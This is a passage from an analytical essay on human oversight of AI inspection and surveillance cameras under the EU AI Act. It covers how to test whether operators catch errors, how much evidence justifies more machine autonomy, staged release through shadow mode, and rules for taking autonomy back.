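Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together tended to do worse on decision tasks than whichever was better alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people, and gained accuracy where it was not. This is a serious problem for a law that expects people to correct increasingly accurate machines. But it doesn't justify removing the people, because the studies compared performance on set tasks and did not test whether someone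 would notice a dirty lens or listen to a fan holding his passport.

The wording of the Act is the best reply to the critics. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and a person who can't catch errors does not meet that standard. Oversight also can't excuse bad software, because the Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data and risk management. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. Because the legal duties fall on the provider and the deployer, an inquiry that stopped at the operator would be incomplete.

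How far this reply succeeds depends on enforcement. The Act requires that overseers be *able* to do certain things, but it does not define "effectively" or set a minimum share of errors they must catch. The Siemens inspectors who saw only a score were free to overrule the model, but did worse than the model alone. The critics are right that a list of abilities doesn't guarantee better decisions, but their objection is to untested oversight, and a regulator could require tests.

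### How a deployer could prove that oversight works

Many companies would currently have little evidence that their human oversight works. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. The chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether those people have ever caught a mistake.

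The logs that AESIA recommends are a better start because they show how often people override the system. To interpret that figure, the stadium also has to know what share of alerts are false, which it must learn from another source, such as identity checks at the gate. Suppose the stadium's operator confirms 200 alerts in a row. If 1 alert in 200 is false, there is a 37% chance that all 200 were right, so her record doesn't suggest carelessness. If 10 in 28 are false, as in the first watchlist example, she has probably accepted about 70 wrong matches.

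Forced errors, such as planted false matches, give more direct evidence and can show whether two operators make the same mistakes. If two operators working separately each accept 20 of 100 planted false matches, and 15 of those are the same, the second operator catches only 5 of the 20 errors the first one misses. The stadium should then look for a different kind of check.

The stadium should set the pass mark before it runs the test. If it wants the pair to let through fewer than 5% of false matches, they need to reject about 60 in a row, by the same rule as in the steel example. It should also mix in genuine matches and count how many the operators reject, because a pair who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the false ones.

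None of this shows whether the operator could stop the system. The stadium can test this with a drill on a match day. After the stewards have been told about the drill, an observer sends the operator obviously wrong alerts and times how long she takes to switch the system off. If she has to phone a manager for permission first, she doesn't have the authority that Article 26 requires.

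## What should set the level of oversight?

The AI Act requires oversight to suit a system's risks, level of autonomy and setting, but gives no method for deciding what suits a particular camera. Before setting the level of oversight, a factory or police force has to measure several things separately for each action an alert can trigger. The same alert might lock a school's doors and send armed police, and those responses may need different levels of oversight.

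| What matters | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of a wrong action | Harm per false alert and per miss, and the time and money needed to undo it |
| Time available | Seconds until a response comes too late, compared with the time reviewers actually take |
| Base rate and alert volume | Alerts per shift in a trial at the planned threshold, and the share that are right |
| Accuracy under working conditions | Misses and false alerts on images from the place where the system will run |
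| Whether the reviewer has information the machine lacks | Share of the machine's errors that reviewers correct with that information and without it |
| Whether failures become visible | Share of planted errors that somebody notices, and how soon |
| Whether the affected person can contest the result | Time a wrongly flagged volunteer with genuine documents needs to clear their name |

### Severity, reversibility and real conditions

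Safety engineers often express severity as a maximum failure rate. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the rates that an international standard allows for equipment in occasional use, from one failure in 10 uses for the least critical parts to one in 10,000 for the most critical. For a key aircraft component, the limit is one failure in a billion flight hours. By comparison, the best image classifiers the paper cites left the right answer out of their top five guesses about once in 100 images.

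A vision model can meet such a limit even if it fails more often than that on individual pictures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calculates the hit rate a model needs per image from the failure rate that a safety analysis allows for the whole system. Its example is a sign that the camera sees several times, but the same method would work for a gun. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures of a gun, the model recognises it in 80% of pictures, and the system raises an alert after three hits. If the misses are independent, the system will fail to raise an alert for about one gun in 13,000. But a gun that is half hidden in one picture is probably half hidden in the next, so the real failure rate could be far higher.

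Reversibility depends partly on design. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier version of a program does not undo what the program has already done in the outside world. In a factory, correcting an inspection threshold at noon won't bring back the faulty parts shipped that morning. If the factory holds each batch for a day before shipping, most of those errors become reversible, and it can safely give the machine more freedom.

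Accuracy under working conditions is the hardest of the seven to measure. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that the pictures in a test set are almost never a random sample of what a camera will see. Sunny scenes may be easier to collect than dark ones, and people may pose for the camera. Collecting more pictures with the same bias doesn't help. They conclude that such tests provide little statistical basis for judging models.

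That conclusion is too strong for a production line. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all of one hospital's X-rays from a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if the X-rays change little from year to year. A factory can save every picture from a line and test a random selection. Police can't easily do this with a street camera, because they delete the faces that set off no alert. The volunteers who walked past the cameras in Essex knew about the test, which may have changed how they walked or where they looked.

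### Four ways to combine the measurements

Someone still has to turn these measurements into a level of oversight. The AI Act mainly sorts systems into risk classes and attaches duties to each class. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) similarly proposes a human in the loop where real-time judgment can prevent harm, as in clinical decisions, and a human on the loop where monitoring and occasional intervention are enough. In fields such as public policy and defence, people would also keep ultimate authority over the system's objectives.

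Risk classes are crude but predictable. A supplier knows its duties before it writes any software, and can't escape them with an optimistic estimate of its error rate. The classes work badly when one product can trigger very different actions. Gun-detecting cameras probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, so Article 14 would require the same oversight whether a detection sends armed police or plays a recorded announcement.

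An expected-cost calculation, like the one in the factory example, assesses each action separately. Its main advantage is that it includes the reviewer's mistakes, so a manager can see when a human check does more harm than good, as the recheck of rejected circuit boards did when the inspector was wrong 5% of the time. In a system of risk classes, that recheck would appear to make the process safer.

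The calculation works badly for watchlists because an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. Suppose a city's cameras cause ten wrongful stops a year. The expected harm is the same whether ten people are stopped once each or one lookalike is stopped ten times, but most people would consider the second result much less fair. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use expected harm to price autonomous actions, but treat legal and ethical legitimacy as a separate concern from economic viability.

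Another approach is to start with little autonomy and extend it in stages as evidence accumulates. People can then observe how the system behaves at a new site instead of having to predict it, and they catch many of the early errors before they do harm. This works well for common defects but badly for guns in schools, because a school may go decades without one, and the system's record there would contain only false alerts and uneventful days.

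In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system's authority should match the safeguards around it, and that a higher level of autonomy isn't inherently better. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. After 18 interviews with senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation, they dropped the assumption, suggested by talk of stages, that more autonomy is always the goal.

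Rights-based limits rule out some actions however accurate the system becomes. For example, police in the EU may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone because of a retrospective face match alone. The best argument for such limits is that some objections have nothing to do with errors. Even a system that never misidentified anyone could frighten people away from a protest. A limit that lapsed once the software was accurate enough would end just when the police were best able to identify everyone in the crowd.

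A strict limit is hard to defend when scanning faces in a railway station could find a kidnapped child, and most passengers would presumably accept the scan. The AI Act's ban on live recognition therefore has an exception for finding victims and missing people. But the exception requires someone to weigh the benefits and harms of each search, which the ban was meant to avoid.

These approaches can work together. The American railway waiver requires at least one visual inspection a week, however good the measurements are, and each railroad's results determine whether it must go back to two.

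### A loop around a loop

Two frameworks from 2026 offer more detailed guidance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides any overseen system into a *task layer* and an *oversight layer* around it. The task layer is the work itself, including the AI and the people who use it. In the oversight layer, people monitor the work, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene and, if necessary, do so. They then watch the results and repeat the process.

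The oversight layer usually needs at least three roles. On the circuit-board line, a supervisor would correct individual rejections as they happened. An engineer would study weeks of results and retrain the model if its performance had drifted. A compliance officer would make sure the line met its legal and contractual obligations. One person can hold several of these roles and can also belong to the task layer. Baum and Laux helped write the framework, so it is not independent support for their views.

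The framework is most useful for finding out why oversight fails. Overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, and their intervention must work in the circumstances. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers' only intervention was to cancel the alert. The principal had received the cancellation but did not notice it, and it did not stop her from reporting the alert.

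A police force applying the framework to a watchlist would add someone who studies patterns across many alerts and someone who checks legal compliance. One engineer might handle most of the oversight when the system inspects for cosmetic flaws. But Gaube and colleagues don't provide a rule for how much the machine may decide alone. They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

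### Four modes for critical infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) come closer to such a rule in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They propose four modes of oversight for robots and other AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, transport and water supply.

| Mode | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| Fully automated | Routine tasks, and actions too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
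| Human on the loop | Predictive maintenance and normal operation |
| Human in the loop | High-consequence decisions, such as how to restore service after a failure |
| Human in command | Crises, in which people set the goals, limits and rules for the AI |

An operator can use several modes at once or switch between them. In rail inspection, a human on the loop would suit the routine search for cracks, and a human in the loop the decision to close a line. A watchlist match would need a human in the loop because it could lead to an arrest, while human command would suit the choice of whom to put on the list. Inspection for cosmetic flaws is outside the framework's scope, but the risk is low enough for full automation.

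The suspected gun is hard to place in the framework because the consequences of an error favor human approval, while the shortage of time favors automation. Sharma and Pursiainen include both criteria but don't explain which should prevail. They also recommend operators on the loop for surveillance at places such as bank branches, where a camera might well see a gun. Nobody has tested their conceptual framework on a working system, and they call for further research.

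### How many defects does a factory need to test?

A factory that wants to let a camera pass parts without human checks might require a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. The formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, is the one behind the zero-error bound used for the steel pictures. If *p* is the highest acceptable error rate and *α* the accepted chance of approving a system that is no better than that, the number of tests without an error must be at least

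*N* = −ln(*α*)/*p*.

To show with 95% confidence (*α* = 0.05) that it misses no more than one defect in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001), the system has to catch about 3,000 defects in a row. Only defective parts count towards that total. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) makes this point about software that recognises stop signs, because a picture without a stop sign can't show whether the software would have missed one. If one part in 1,000 is defective, the factory has to examine about 3 million parts to find 3,000 defects.

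The line that makes 1,800 boards an hour would need ten weeks of non-stop production to make 3 million boards. Somebody would also have to inspect them for defects without relying on the system under test. At ten seconds a board, that would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

Even a good system can easily fail this test, since a single miss is enough. The factory can allow a few misses if it tests more defects and sets the limit in advance. The last column below shows the chance of passing for a system whose true miss rate is 1 in 5,000, one-fifth of the highest rate the factory accepts.

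| Misses allowed | Known defects needed | Parts at one defect per 1,000 | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million | 87% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million | 98% |

The formula assumes independent cases. If a factory sent 30 faulty boards past the camera 100 times each to save time, it would get 3,000 results, but they would cover only 30 faults. Tests with replica guns have the same problem. At one walk a minute, a school could complete 3,000 tests in 50 hours, but they would involve only a few replicas, a few members of staff and one set of corridors. The school would learn little about how well the system detects a different gun carried by a different person.

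Some published rules for extending autonomy require far less evidence. In *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), an agent that helps release software may start proposing actions for human approval after 30 recommendations with 85% accuracy. It moves to its highest level of autonomy after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations. A hundred deployments without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of 3%. That rate may be acceptable for a software release that the team can reverse in minutes, but it would be reckless for inspecting vials of medicine.

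### Running silently beside people

A factory can collect much of this evidence before it gives the system any authority, by running the kind of trial Klein recommends, where nobody acts on the software's decisions. Engineers call this *shadow mode*. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which is about replacing software components in robots, uses the same method to compare a new version with the one in control.

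*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in computer operations, sets out a longer sequence. The software first works through past cases, then runs in shadow mode, then acts with human approval. It may act alone only after repeated good results from shadow mode and small live trials, and only within fixed limits. In a factory, a small live trial might cover one line on the day shift, when the engineers are present.

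Inspectors must not see the software's answers during shadow mode. If they do, automation bias may make them agree with its mistakes, and their agreement will look like evidence that the software is accurate.

Shadow mode also fails to reveal errors that people and the software share. In the earlier example, four-fifths of the faults are easy to see and the rest are faint cracks. Inspectors find 95% of the easy faults and 20% of the cracks, so of 1,000 faulty boards they find 800, including 40 with cracks. Suppose the software misses one crack in ten and nothing else. It will miss 4 of the 800 faults that the inspectors know about, an apparent miss rate of 0.5%. Its true miss rate is 2%, or 20 of the 1,000. To discover this, the factory would need an independent check for faults, such as an electrical test of every board in the trial.

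Researchers have proposed staged release more often than they have tried it. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes a series of tests for AI agents that interpret satellite images during disasters, including trials on past emergencies and then on live ones in shadow mode. The emergency services that would use the agents would set the pass marks. No agent had formally passed even the first test, and nobody had published a shadow-mode study of one. The paper concludes that current evidence supports only assistive roles.

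The American track-inspection waivers are an example of autonomy introduced in stages, though the stages have not been small or quick. FreightWaves reports that CSX planned to start using the national waiver on more than 3,000 miles of route. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that three commuter railroads received similar waivers between 1974 and 2003, one of which is still in force with no end date.

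### When to take autonomy back

It should be harder for a system to gain autonomy than to lose it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes an AI agent that needs both evidence of competence at a task and a person's recorded approval before it can do more of that task alone. It loses that autonomy automatically if the quality of its work falls. This makes sense when too much autonomy would let out faulty products and too little would only waste some staff time.

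*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends a return to shadow mode when the evidence, the interface or the operating conditions change materially. A circuit-board factory could turn this into a short list of triggers:

- The system passes a planted defect.
- An audit finds more faults among the passed boards than the agreed limit.
- The reject rate leaves its normal range and nobody can explain why.
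- The factory changes the camera, the lighting, the software or the supplier of a visible component.
- Staff fall behind with the audits, so the factory no longer knows how well the system is working.

The response can depend on the trigger. *Governed Capability Evolution* distinguishes between removing a component at once, moving it back to testing or shadow mode, and restricting it to lower-risk settings. Missing a planted defect might justify stopping the line, while a new supplier might justify running the system in shadow mode for a week on boards with that supplier's parts.

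The railway waiver shows how to write such a rule. A railroad must calculate its defect rates by the Saturday after each measuring run. If either rate is over the limit, the normal schedule of visual inspections resumes the following week. For a year, the railroad can't change which lines the waiver covers, so it can't drop a line because of bad results. It must also report any missed inspections and whether the measuring equipment was working properly.

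However, the rule's limits apply to the number of defects that the measuring train finds, so a worn sensor that missed half of them would make the railroad's figures look better. Checking the reported defects at the track wouldn't reveal this, but a monthly run over a test section with known defects would.

Withdrawal also requires people who can take over. A railroad that had dismissed half of its inspectors could not quickly return to two inspections a week, and a factory's former inspectors may have found other jobs. An organisation that counts the whole inspection wage bill as a saving has probably given up its ability to reverse the decision.

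Regulators also need evidence when they refuse to extend autonomy. Aii, an advocacy group that favours the technology, reports in *automated track inspection goes national* that the appeals court that overturned the refusal of BNSF's request called the regulator's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious". A regulator that states in advance what results it wants is less likely to lose such a case.

### Four cases

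The table applies the seven criteria to four of the targets. It assumes that the cosmetic flaw is on a cheap product.

| | Cosmetic flaw | Cracked rail | Watchlist match | Suspected gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a false alert | A good part scrapped | Slow trains until staff have checked the rail | A wrongful stop or arrest | Armed police confront an innocent person |
| Harm from a miss | A complaint | A derailment | A wanted person walks past | No early warning of an attack |
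| Time available | Under a second, or hours if rejects wait in a bin | Unknown, because the crack may break under the next train | Until the person walks away | Seconds or minutes |
| Base rate | Often fairly high | Low | About one correct alert per 1,500 faces in London | So low that most alerts are probably false |
| Accuracy in use | Easy to sample, if people agree on the standard | Testable on rails with known cracks | Volunteers can test it, with some bias | Staff can test it with replicas, but not in a real attack |
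| What a person can add | Little | A close inspection of the rail | Identity documents and a conversation | Knowledge of the school, or a view of the scene |
| How a miss comes to light | Audits and returned products | The next test, or a derailment | Usually it doesn't | In an attack |
| Who can contest an error | A customer can return the product | Passengers don't know about it | The person stopped, but only afterwards | The person confronted, at some danger |

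The next table gives suggested levels on the ten-level scale. These levels are judgments based on the criteria, and nobody has tested them as a set. At level 4 the machine suggests and a person decides, at level 5 it acts if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs a person.

| | Alerting | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
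| Cosmetic flaw | 7: flags the part in a log | 7: rejects it within agreed limits | 7: gate moves it to a bin |
| Cracked rail | 7: marks every suspected crack for an analyst | 6 for a temporary speed limit, 4 for a repair | 7 for the speed limit, 1 for the repair |
| Watchlist match | 7: alerts officers nearby | 4: officer decides whether to stop the person | 1: officer approaches |
| Suspected gun | 7: alerts the reviewers and nobody else | 5 for locking doors, 4 for sending police | 7 for the doors, 1 for the police |

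Alerting is at the same level throughout because software that needed approval to raise an alert would be useless. The people who receive the alert vary, however. At Kenwood, the number of people notified caused more trouble than the software's autonomy.

Nearly all the criteria favour autonomy for the cosmetic flaw. The exception is accuracy, which the factory can't measure until its inspectors agree on which scratches are acceptable.

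For the cracked rail, severity and time point to different levels of oversight. Cracks inside a rail are a different problem from track geometry, and railroads look for them with special test vehicles, usually by ultrasound. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Rail Integrity and Track Safety Standards* (2020) allows these vehicles to test without stopping. In its earlier proposal, the Federal Railroad Administration (2019) explained that the vehicle sends its data to an analyst at a central office, and staff then check the suspected flaws at the track. The proposal gave staff between 24 and 84 hours to check, depending on the type of flaw, while the old rule required them to check some flaws immediately and the rest within four hours.

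Testing without stops lets a railroad cover more track, but a dangerous crack may go unreviewed for longer. An automatic speed limit for the most serious alerts would reduce the risk in the meantime, and an analyst could cancel it within minutes. But false alerts would delay trains, so the limit makes sense only if such alerts are fairly rare.

Inspectors do not always have time for more checking. In 2021, a passenger train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. Investigators blamed the accident partly on worn rail and other track defects, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. They thought the railroad's inspector had probably missed the defects because of his workload. A flagging threshold so low that it sent inspectors to hundreds of harmless marks could make such misses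 more likely.

In the case of the suspected gun, the number of alerts limits what the school can automate. At the invented costs used earlier, locking the doors is worthwhile if the chance of a gun is above about 0.5%. Fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's alerts required a call to the police, so an unreviewed alert is close to that threshold. At the rate the students' lawyer gives, locking the doors after every alert would cause about 4,400 needless lockdowns a year across the county's schools. A few seconds of human review would prevent most of them, but in a real attack that delay could lead to deaths.

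For the watchlist match, making failures visible conflicts with privacy, because the police delete the faces that would show whom they missed. Tests with volunteers give less certain evidence, so a force that respects the privacy of passers-by will know less about how often its cameras fail.
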